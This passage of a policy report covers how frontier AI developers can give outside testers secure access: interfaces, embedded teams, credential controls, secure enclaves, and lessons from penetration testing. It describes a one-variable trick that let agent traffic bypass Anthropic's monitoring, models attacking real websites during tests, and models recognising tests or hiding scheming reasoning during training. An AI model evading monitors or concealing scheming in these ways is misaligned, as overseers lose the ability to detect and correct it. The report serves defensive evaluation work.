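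In October, NIST, NSA and CISA also responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. Among other things, the agencies ask testers to verify containment before resuming work and to tell affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. Their definition of an incident covers actions that break "explicit or implicit" limits, so it includes a model attacking a real company even if, as in Anthropic's cases, nobody wrote down that real companies were out of bounds.

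### One supplier, four developers

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reported in August that three developers' disclosures involved the same evaluator. Google has since become the fourth. Because these developers used the same evaluator, its mistakes affected all of them, and models from different companies attacked the same real website.

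The evidence was also easy to misread because the developers shared a supplier. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can now do, while one faulty test environment is better evidence of how companies manage their suppliers. Ordinary test results can be misread in the same way. If four developers publish reassuring scores from one vendor's environment, a flaw in that environment could distort all four scores, and readers may mistake them for independent confirmation.

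When developers share a supplier, they can learn of a fault quickly once someone finds it. OpenAI heard about the open connection five days after Anthropic found it. With four separate vendors, each developer might have had to discover its own problem. But at least one client has to look, and for months none did. If all four had independently checked the boundary, each with only an even chance of noticing the open connection, the chance that all of them missed it would have been one in 16.

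Such checks would be easier to arrange than a larger supply of testers. Few organisations can build realistic hacking tests, and those that can already work together. UK AISI and Irregular published joint research on how much computing such tests need. The investigations also rely on the same organisation. Anthropic has engaged METR to examine its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, and UK AISI said it intended to have METR review its own.

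## How can a developer let testers in without handing over the model?

A developer can let people use or study a model through interfaces it controls, without giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane named this approach structured access in 2022 and proposed it as a middle ground between publishing a model and keeping it private. Meta's LLaMA leak a year later showed the risk of handing out copies.

Shevlane was mostly concerned with ordinary use, but testers need more than customers do. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied which functions outside researchers would need from such a service. According to Hurel and colleagues, the two researchers distinguished between sampling a model's answers, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it, and noted that it was unclear which functions researchers would find most useful. Developers still decide on access case by case.

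The designs now in use or under discussion range from a restricted endpoint to having testers work in the developer's office. All of them can keep the weights on the developer's own machines, but they differ in what else the tester learns, and therefore in which attacks the tester can try.

### Access through an interface

The simplest design is a set of tiered endpoints. One might serve the finished product with all its safeguards, another a helpful-only version, and a third some earlier checkpoints. Each tester's credential opens only the endpoints the test requires. The tester can send prompts and read the answers, and perhaps the reasoning traces, but can't see the weights, internal activity or training data. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, applies the same idea outside formal testing by giving vetted security researchers more permissive models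 for defensive work.

Someone who steals a tester's credential can still collect answers for distillation or use a helpful-only model to cause harm. The tiers also work only if the server checks which models each credential covers, and that check may have been missing when outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview.

An interface can also let testers do more than send prompts. A tester might request the activity of one layer while the model reads a certain text, or upload examples for fine-tuning. The developer's servers run the job, then return the layer's activity or open a private endpoint to the fine-tuned copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss this as "de facto" white-box access, in which testers run processes on a model without copying its parameters.

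Even if the weights stay hidden, a tester can learn something about them from the numbers the developer returns. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester could work out a model's width from token probabilities, as Carlini and colleagues did. They add that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct internal parameters, possibly even weights. A developer can reduce this risk by returning data only from the layers the test needs and tracking how much each tester has received. Because a tester may have trained the refusals out of a fine-tuned copy, the developer should give each copy an expiry date, then delete it along with the examples used to make it.

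### Access inside the developer's systems

Testers often think of a new method halfway through a test, and a fixed interface may not support it. A locked remote workspace lets them log in to a computer that the developer runs and write their own programs there. These programs can call the model, train a probe or search the developer's test reports. Testers see the results on screen but can't copy files out themselves, and a reviewer checks anything they want to take away. Researchers who study confidential health records already work under similar rules.

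A developer can keep the weights on a separate machine that can't be read from the workspace, and Hurel and colleagues also recommend secure enclaves for work that involves the weights. An intruder who finds a flaw in the isolation might still reach the rest of the company's network. A tester can also photograph the screen, and someone who steals the tester's credentials can log in from anywhere.

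Testers who work in a supervised room on the developer's site do not need a remote login. They use the developer's computer, hand over any personal devices at the door and may have an escort. In their paper on embedding, Charnock and colleagues describe several precedents. Banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room, their own workstations and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers at a lawyer's office. The rules forbid them to take copies away and require a log of each inspection.

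In such a room, a developer can show testers material that it wouldn't expose over the internet, such as samples of training data or the exact thresholds of its filters, and can keep unrelated projects out of sight. The main remaining risk is what testers remember, which can't include a trillion weights but could easily include a training method or a way past a filter.

### Testers with employee-like access

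Embedded testers have more access than testers in a supervised room, because they work among the developer's staff and can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its engineers. Charnock and colleagues think embedded testers should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that a developer should give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible, and a year later METR carried out an evaluation of this kind at Anthropic.

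METR found a flaw there that testing through an endpoint could not have revealed, because it was in Anthropic's monitoring rather than in the model. The monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, could remove that label from an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitoring. METR called such vulnerabilities "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

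In September 2026, Apollo Research made a broader case for embedding. It argued that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo gave three reasons why final testing falls short:

- Developers use models internally long before they release them, and a misaligned model could start running without authorisation inside the company or tamper with its successor.
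- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model, for example whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so a deceptive one could appear harmless under evaluation, as Apollo Research (2026) had explained in May.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already told Axios in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

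Some evidence from training supports this. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 in which written signs that the model recognised a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also point out that scheming can increase during training and then become hidden if the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. A tester with only the final version might then see nothing wrong.

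These are stronger arguments for early access than for embedding testers at the company. A developer can serve checkpoints through an endpoint just as it serves released models, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. A model that recognises tests may also recognise those of an embedded tester. Embedding matters most for Apollo's second point, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a copy of the company's monitoring system matches the real one, which changes constantly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers both kinds of question. Apollo is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their controls and whether tests can bring out this behaviour. It is also studying whether the behaviour occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

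Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but it argues that specialists could pool their expertise on scheming by AI models and share it across several developers. Apollo earns money from this work, so it gains if embedding outside specialists at developers becomes standard.

### Objections to embedding

Developers have reason to worry about what embedded testers learn. A tester may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and staff may say more over lunch than in a formal interview. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating testers away from such projects, giving them company devices, screening what they take off site and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They compare this wait to the one-year period in which certain senior American bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they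 supervised. The comparison is loose because the examiners' rule restricts work for the supervised bank, while a developer would be more concerned about testers joining its rivals.

They add that a tester bound by such terms could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. That seems right about changes of job, but it doesn't address testers whose current employer also works for rivals. Apollo's plan to spread expertise across developers would make such testers more common. Apollo suggests that the tester review sensitive internals and report only a conclusion. This would keep the details from the public and other developers, as long as the tester can be trusted with them.

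Embedding also has a security advantage, because an embedded tester can work entirely on the developer's machines. Remote testing puts credentials on the internet and relies on the tester's own network. A developer that fears outside hackers more than dishonest testers may find an embedded team safer than a remote one with equally deep access.

Embedding may also reduce testers' independence, because the developer controls the building, the accounts and the scope of the work. In July and August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They received a fuller set of transcripts when they asked, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.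 Readers told only that the investigators had worked on site might overestimate what they could check.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if testers lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of testers but concluded that the November agreements did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Apollo's own announcement describes "scoped rules of access", which supports that conclusion. A narrow scope may be sensible for a pilot, but readers should judge an embedded test by what the testers could access and whom they could question.

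### Controls on the tester's account

Most of these designs depend on someone's account. Hurel and colleagues list measures against most of their security risks and assign them either to the developer or to the developer and tester jointly. These are the ones that concern access:

| Control | Purpose | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys and multifactor authentication | A stolen password isn't enough to log in | Developer |
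| Least privilege | Each user gets only the access the task needs, for only as long as it needs it | Developer |
| Automatic expiry of credentials | Access ends on time even if everyone forgets about it | Developer |
| Need-to-know approval and review of query patterns | Someone has to justify access, and unusual use stands out | Developer |
| Session logging and review | Both sides can reconstruct what happened | Joint |
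| Closing checklist and procedures for departing testers | No account or key outlives the test | Joint |
| Expiry clauses and a search for dormant accounts | The contract backs up the technical cut-off | Joint |

A hardware key is a small physical device that the user must have at hand to log in. It would have done little to protect METR in March 2026, when a thief got an API key out of an AI agent, because programs use API keys without a person present. API keys need their own spending limits and expiry dates.

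Hurel and colleagues warn about testers sharing credentials inadequately, but personal accounts aren't on the list. The other controls work much better with personal accounts. If five people share an account, the developer can tell from the log that the testing firm downloaded a file but not who did it, and can't remove one person without locking out the rest. The developer should give each tester an account, and the testing firm should tell the developer the same day someone leaves the team.

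The list gives the tester no sole responsibilities, and most of the procedures are joint. This could leave gaps, since Anthropic and Irregular both helped check their test environment and neither noticed the open connection. A contract could avoid this by naming one person for each task and a second person to confirm that it is done.

### A two-week test

Suppose a testing firm has two weeks to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. That is only half of what the EU code considers appropriate for most tests, so delays would be costly. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the testers use a locked remote workspace. The access plan might look like this:

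- **Named users:** Three testers each get a personal account and a hardware key. Adding a fourth requires approval from a named employee of the developer.
- **One frozen version:** The endpoint serves a single checkpoint, which the developer doesn't change during the test. If it has to fix something, it gives the new version a new name and the testers decide what to rerun. It also keeps the old version so that someone can repeat the tests later.
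- **Quotas:** The firm plans 20 tasks with three attempts at each and up to 10 million tokens per attempt, or 600 million tokens in all. The developer allows 750 million to leave room for failed runs, and a named engineer can raise the limit within a day.
- **Expiry:** All credentials stop working at six in the evening on the second Friday. An extension needs fresh approval.
- **Approved exports:** Scores and the draft report can leave the workspace once a reviewer has checked them for secrets. Transcripts that contain working attacks stay inside. The reviewer has one business day to answer and must explain any refusal in writing.

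Before the test starts, both sides should try to load a public web page from the test environment and try to call a different model with the testers' credentials. Both attempts should fail. The first check would have exposed the fault at Irregular, and the second would have exposed the fault that reportedly let outsiders use Mythos.

When the test ends, the developer cancels the keys, deletes any fine-tuned copies and tries to log in with the old credentials. LiteLLM's staff did not cancel a leaked key when they removed it from public view. The two sides then sign a list of the data that the testing firm has kept, with the date by which the firm will destroy it.

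The plan wouldn't stop an intruder who took over a tester's laptop during a session. The intruder would already be past the hardware key and could use the model until the quota ran out or somebody noticed. But they would reach only one version of one model, with no direct route to the weights, and would lose access by the second Friday.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much bigger than anything a tester normally needs to take away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, while a long written report is a few megabytes at most. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, as a second barrier in case an intruder gets into those machines.

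At one megabyte a second, an intruder could copy out a terabyte of weights in about 12 days, within the two-week test. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take about three years, and the intruder could copy only 12 gigabytes, or 1.2% of the file, in two weeks. Even if the intruder compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take more than nine months, which gives the developer much longer to notice.

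The cap must apply to total outgoing traffic. If each connection were allowed ten kilobytes a second, an intruder with 100 connections could still send out one megabyte a second. Servers that answer the public normally send far more than ten kilobytes a second, so the developer would need to run the test model on separate machines. A network cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the model out of the building on a hard drive.

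At roughly four bytes per token, a cap of ten kilobytes a second still lets out about 2,500 tokens of text a second. At that rate, a tester could copy out as many tokens as there were in the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model, which one estimate puts at 6.4 billion, in about a month. The developer therefore has to rely on the token quota, rather than the cap, to stop distillation. Neither limit stops a tester from remembering how a filter works and describing it to someone else.

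### What the controls cost

Detailed logs show the developer the tester's methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers, like developers, need privacy, partly to protect secret test questions. If those questions end up in the training data, the next model may score well because it has seen the answers. A developer could also patch the particular attacks it sees in the logs without fixing the underlying weakness.

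One compromise is to record who connected, when, and how much they used the model, but to lock away the content of the prompts unless there is an incident. A security team could hold the key, and the people who train models would have no access. But this makes it harder to check query patterns for signs of distillation, because a person or program has to read the prompts to do so. The tester would also have to trust the developer to keep the two teams apart.

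Tight limits can make a model look safer than it is. With a quota of 1,000 attempts, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Export limits have a similar effect on tests of a model's internals. In a model with a width of 5,000 and two bytes per number, one layer's activity for one token takes ten kilobytes. If exports are limited to ten kilobytes a second, exporting that layer's activity for a text of 1,000 tokens would take nearly 17 minutes. The tester would have to run the analysis inside the workspace and export only the results, so the workspace needs enough computing power and the right software.

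Quotas are hardest to set for hacking tests. The plan above allows 10 million tokens per attempt, but in UK AISI's tests, models were still improving at 100 million. Sixty attempts at that length would use 6 billion tokens, close to the estimated size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning set. Much of that would be text the model reads, such as tool output, and this text is less useful to a distiller than the text the model writes. Separate quotas for reading and writing would let the developer allow long attempts without giving away as much of the model's output.

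## Can secure hardware and cryptography replace trust?

When a developer promises not to look at a tester's prompts, the tester usually has no way to check. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as half of the mutual privacy problem. By their definition, a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to hide, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions.

Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner shouldn't be able to look into, can solve much of the trust problem for tests that run as a fixed program. The two sides must still trust the chip's manufacturer, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the people who checked the software. That is often easier than trusting each other, but attacks published since 2025 show that the enclaves' protection can fail.

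The developer mainly wants to hide its model's weights, design and training methods, while the tester mainly wants to keep its questions out of the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

A tester may also want to hide how it scores the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and made the cars behave differently during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

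Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues didn't know whether testers get this promise, or how testers could verify it. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. A neutral intermediary could run the test instead, but both sides would have to show it their secrets.

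### How an enclave protects both sides

An enclave can do much of the intermediary's job. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions and produce the results. Both read the source code. Either can build the finished software from it and calculate the software's fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the software.
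2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
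4. Each side sends the enclave a random number, which must appear in the signed report so that nobody can reuse an old one. Each then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Only that enclave holds the key to decrypt them.
6. The program runs the test. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
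7. The results go to whichever side the agreement names, and the enclave shuts down, which destroys its keys.

The side that rents the machine can switch it off, but has no other advantage.

Reading the code can be difficult because it may also be secret. A developer's code for running its model reveals the model's design, and a tester's scoring code may reveal the test. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two grids of numbers but not opening a network connection.

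### What the signature proves

The signed report, called remote attestation, proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software, and the random number proves that the report is new. Neither proves that the software is free of flaws or that the test is good.

The signature also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. The developer could load an older version, or one with extra training to refuse dangerous questions, and the signature would still be valid. Bucknall and colleagues see an incentive to do this, because the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit.

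A cryptographic hash can serve as a fingerprint of a model's weights. The hash function turns a file of any size into a string, typically 64 characters long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The developer can publish the string safely because nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. If the test program calculates the hash of the model it has loaded and includes that hash in the signed results, readers know exactly which weights the results describe.

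Testers still don't know which weights the public is using. A developer with ordinary servers could publish the audited model's hash and serve a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the public service in enclaves too. The enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit and stops if it doesn't. Users receive each answer with a signed statement that links it to their prompt, the model and the audit result. They can take that statement to a regulator if the model misbehaves.

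Some developers are moving in this direction for other reasons. Anthropic, which wants to protect its model weights as well as its users, has worked with Irregular on "confidential inference", in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing something similar.

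Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour, because the product also includes filters, standing instructions and tools, which need their own fingerprints. A mismatch may also be harmless. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a new hash. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. Someone still has to test whether the compressed model behaves the same way.

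Bucknall and colleagues suggest an easier step that developers could take now, which is to give every version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The tester would have to trust the developer to report the correct identifier, but a developer that secretly swapped models would have to lie in writing.

### Systems in use so far

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, free software for running calculations on data that the user can't see. In the basic workflow, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. This protects the owner but not the researcher, since the owner has to read the question before approving it. OpenMined's later pilots used enclaves to protect both sides, and Schnabl and colleagues built a separate system at the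 University of Cambridge.

| System | Model | Hardware | Test material | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Under 5% loss, an outside estimate for the hardware |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | Ordinary processor cores on Amazon's cloud | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | 10% slower than the same number of cores without an enclave |
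| Double-blind pilots, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One 80-gigabyte H100 on Google's cloud | Unreleased prompts | Under 5% loss, NVIDIA's estimate for the hardware |

Staff from UK AISI and Anthropic took part in the 2024 pilot. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that the model and the data were public stand-ins for secret ones, and that the tester could see the model's whole design. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the pilot couldn't show that either organisation would trust the enclave with something valuable.

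Schnabl and colleagues' system was much more expensive to run, mostly because it had no GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The system was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the price of the cores without an enclave. Compressing the model is a bigger problem for a test because it affected the results. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

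Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this overhead, so speed is no longer a good reason to reject them. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on H100s. On NVIDIA's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% with the right settings and 30% to 40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they published the unfavorable result as well.

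Model size may be an obstacle. A terabyte of weights would need the memory of at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of many machines as their next step.

### The Gemini pilots

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both sides put real secrets into an enclave. In the first, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test with its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

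*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the weights. The technical report by Trask and colleagues supports a weaker claim. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so the testers couldn't inspect all of Google's code or confine it to the approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because the build requires private signing keys. The testers also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

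Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. In these pilots, the cloud provider was Google, the developer from which the testers were hiding their questions. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, and the prompts were probably much safer than they would have been at an ordinary endpoint. But a tester that seriously distrusted Google would have wanted to use another company's cloud and check the report itself.

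The model was also a relatively low-risk choice. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. The pilots show that a large company's security staff and lawyers will approve the idea for a real product, but not that a developer would put its newest unreleased model into an enclave. NIST is now working with OpenMined on tests of this kind.

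### Cryptography without special chips

Some cryptographic methods can protect secrets without relying on a chip manufacturer. They are much slower than enclaves, so for now they suit only small parts of a test.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model, identified by a published fingerprint, while keeping the weights secret. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that takes 150 seconds per token to do this for Llama-3 8B, a small model. At that rate, proving one 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, and proving 1,000 such answers would take nearly two and a half years.

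Other methods are faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one full run of Llama-2-7B, or four and a half days for 1,000 runs. It also offers a much quicker method, in which the developer commits to a record of the calculation, then reveals a small part of it for checking. But the proof includes some of the model's weights and internal activity, which a developer of a closed model would be reluctant to hand over. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated zero-knowledge proofs for AI models as still needing research, and found that none of the four vendors it reviewed sold them.

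Cryptographic proofs protect only the developer, because the developer has to run the model on the tester's prompts to produce a proof and therefore sees those prompts. Their most realistic use is spot checks after a release. A regulator could pick a few answers from the public product and ask the developer to prove that they came from the tested model.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. An enclave does this with hardware. The purely cryptographic version typically splits each secret into random-looking pieces on separate machines, which must keep exchanging data during the calculation. A large language model performs billions of operations for every token, so running a full test this way would be extremely slow.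 Comparing two lists takes far less computation. A tester and a developer could count how many test questions appear in the training data without exchanging either list, although they would miss reworded questions.

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. In principle, a tester could send encrypted questions and the developer could run the model on them without learning what they were. Every operation takes far more computation than it would on unencrypted numbers, which rules this out for a whole frontier model, but simple sums are practical. A tester could plausibly use the method to keep a probe secret. The tester would encrypt the probe's few thousand numbers, and the developer would apply them to the model's internal activity and return an encrypted score. The developer wouldn't learn what the probe was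 designed to detect, and the tester would see only the score. The developer would have to limit the number of probes, because a tester who tried enough of them on the same text could calculate the model's internal activity.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke the protection of the main server enclaves with a device that cost less than $1,000. The device, described in *TEE.fail*, sits between a server's memory and its processor and observes the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers used it to recover the secret key that an Intel chip uses for attestation, which let them sign false reports for programs running with no protection. They could also pass NVIDIA's check for protected GPUs while running the work on an unprotected one. AMD's enclaves were vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

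Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs less than €50 to interfere with memory signals and reach protected data without leaving a trace. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks exploit the same shortcut in the chips, which always encrypt the same data at the same place in memory in the same way, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Changing this would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix.

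Responding to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with the kind of device these attacks use, and that users should understand how well a machine is physically protected. It added that an optional feature on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against.

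Schneier is right about the promise that attracts testers to enclaves, that they needn't trust the machine's owner, but Intel's advice is still the practical way to use existing chips. If the developer hosts the machine, it has the physical access needed to read the questions or forge a report for a different model, and if the tester hosts it, the weights are at risk. The safest place is a data centre that neither side controls. Chuang and colleagues note that some enclave users now check that a chip is in a secure location, or accept only particular chips.

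This again requires some trust in a third party, though less than an ordinary intermediary would need. A dishonest technician would have to find the right server and install the device before the test. KU Leuven's researchers mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes of attack. Few people would go to that trouble for a set of test questions, but some might for a frontier model's weights because they are so valuable. A developer can therefore reasonably use enclaves for an older model and hesitate to use them for its latest one.

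The chip manufacturer remains a single point of failure. If its signing keys leaked, anyone holding them could forge reports. The lowest layers of its software are also secret, so outsiders can't check them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers. Someone would then have to compromise all of the chips to fake a result, but only one to steal the model or the questions.

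### Flawed software inside a sound enclave

Attackers may not need to touch the hardware. In November 2026, Miller described breaches at two companies that run AI models in enclaves for customers. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for attempts to use them. One of the companies was apparently Phala, whose breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, without the enclave's protection. Attackers had also got into its monitoring dashboard.

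At the other company, NEAR AI, the enclave was working, but the software inside it had a control function with no password. A second flaw let outside requests reach that function, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code. Volunteers reviewing the software had noticed the missing password as early as August, but they missed both steps the attacker used to exploit it.

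Attestation would have correctly identified NEAR AI's flawed software, but someone still has to read the code and recognise the flaws. Miller says he was among the reviewers who missed a different flaw at a company called Venice. A test enclave can use simpler software because it runs for a short time and doesn't serve the public. But few testing organisations have staff who could find a subtle flaw in a developer's code, particularly if the developer has blacked out parts of it.

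### Testers who improvise

An enclave can be trusted because its program is fixed in advance, but much adversarial testing involves changing the program along the way. In the 2024 pilot, preparing, approving and running one test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transfers and computing took only 71 seconds of that. At that rate, a tester who rewrote the code 20 times in a day would need about nine hours. In 2026, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review still delayed the work more than computing did.

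The two sides could approve a simple chat program once and let the tester type anything into it. This would suit a tester who is trying out prompts, but not one who writes a new probe after each result or keeps rebuilding a harness. The developer could no longer monitor queries in the ordinary way, so it could not tell whether the tester was looking for flaws, distilling the model or asking a helpful-only version for a weapon design. The approved program would therefore need its own limits on the number of prompts and the length of the answers.

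Secrecy can also make a test worse. After seeing the report of an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this reaction, but reply that better access and information would provide much of the same benefit without giving up independence. That may be true of tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is less convincing for work on safeguards, because a developer can't fix a flaw if it isn't allowed to see the prompt that exposed it. UK AISI and OpenAI made progress on safeguards by showing each other attacks and repairs every week.

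Hacking tests fit badly with enclaves for a different reason. The model needs other machines to attack, and an enclave mainly protects secrets from the computer's owner, not the outside world from the model. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its harness or its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. That seems optimistic, because they also warn that if a login service were left running, an administrator could change the code after the enclave had signed its report. A model that found a similar way to alter the running code might also go undetected.

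### Tests that suit enclaves today

Secure hardware and cryptography are best suited to tests that put a fixed set of secret questions to a model that fits on one machine, with answers that a program or the tester's staff can grade afterwards. These tests gain the most from secrecy, since a single leak can spoil the questions for every later model. For example, a government institute may be unable to show a developer its questions about weapons, and the developer may be unwilling to hand its weights to a government.

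Repeat tests are also suitable. A tester with a library of attacks that broke earlier models could run them against each new version without giving the developer a list of what to patch. The tester would eventually have to disclose the attacks that succeeded so that the developer could fix the flaws, but it could keep the rest for later tests.

An enclave could also discourage developers from publishing only their best result. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and colleagues, who found that one company had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard before publishing the top score. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave posts each signed result to a public log. If the questions never leave the enclave, the developer can't practise on them elsewhere, and anyone can use the log to count its attempts.

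For now, a locked workspace on the developer's own machines is more practical for open-ended attacks, work on safeguards, and studies of a model's internals. The tester can change its code there whenever it likes, but has to trust the developer not to read the code.

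## What has penetration testing learned about vetting testers?

Developers still have to decide whom to let into a locked workspace. Banks and governments face a similar decision when they hire penetration testers, who break into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find flaws. Over about 20 years, they have built up accreditation schemes, security clearances, standard contracts and, in the EU, detailed law. The rules on testers' conduct would suit AI testing with small changes, but the rules on qualifications would be harder to copy. Penetration testing's record also suggests that qualifications are a weak guide to whom a client can trust.

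### Accreditation and clearance

CREST, a non-profit that began in Britain in 2006, accredits testing firms and examines individual testers. To accredit a firm, it reviews the firm's testing methods, its vetting of staff and its protection of clients' data. Individuals take exams at several levels, and the harder ones include breaking into practice systems. Clients benefit from both checks because they need a skilled tester and a firm that will protect their data, and having one doesn't guarantee the other.

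The British government also looks into testers' backgrounds. Under its CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government systems and other critical networks. Their testers need recognised qualifications and usually at least Security Check clearance. Officials examine an applicant's identity, employment, criminal record, finances and any records held by MI5, the domestic security service. They normally expect the applicant to have lived in Britain for about five years. Clearance may identify someone whose debts make them easy to bribe, but the residence rule would exclude many AI specialists, who often move between countries.

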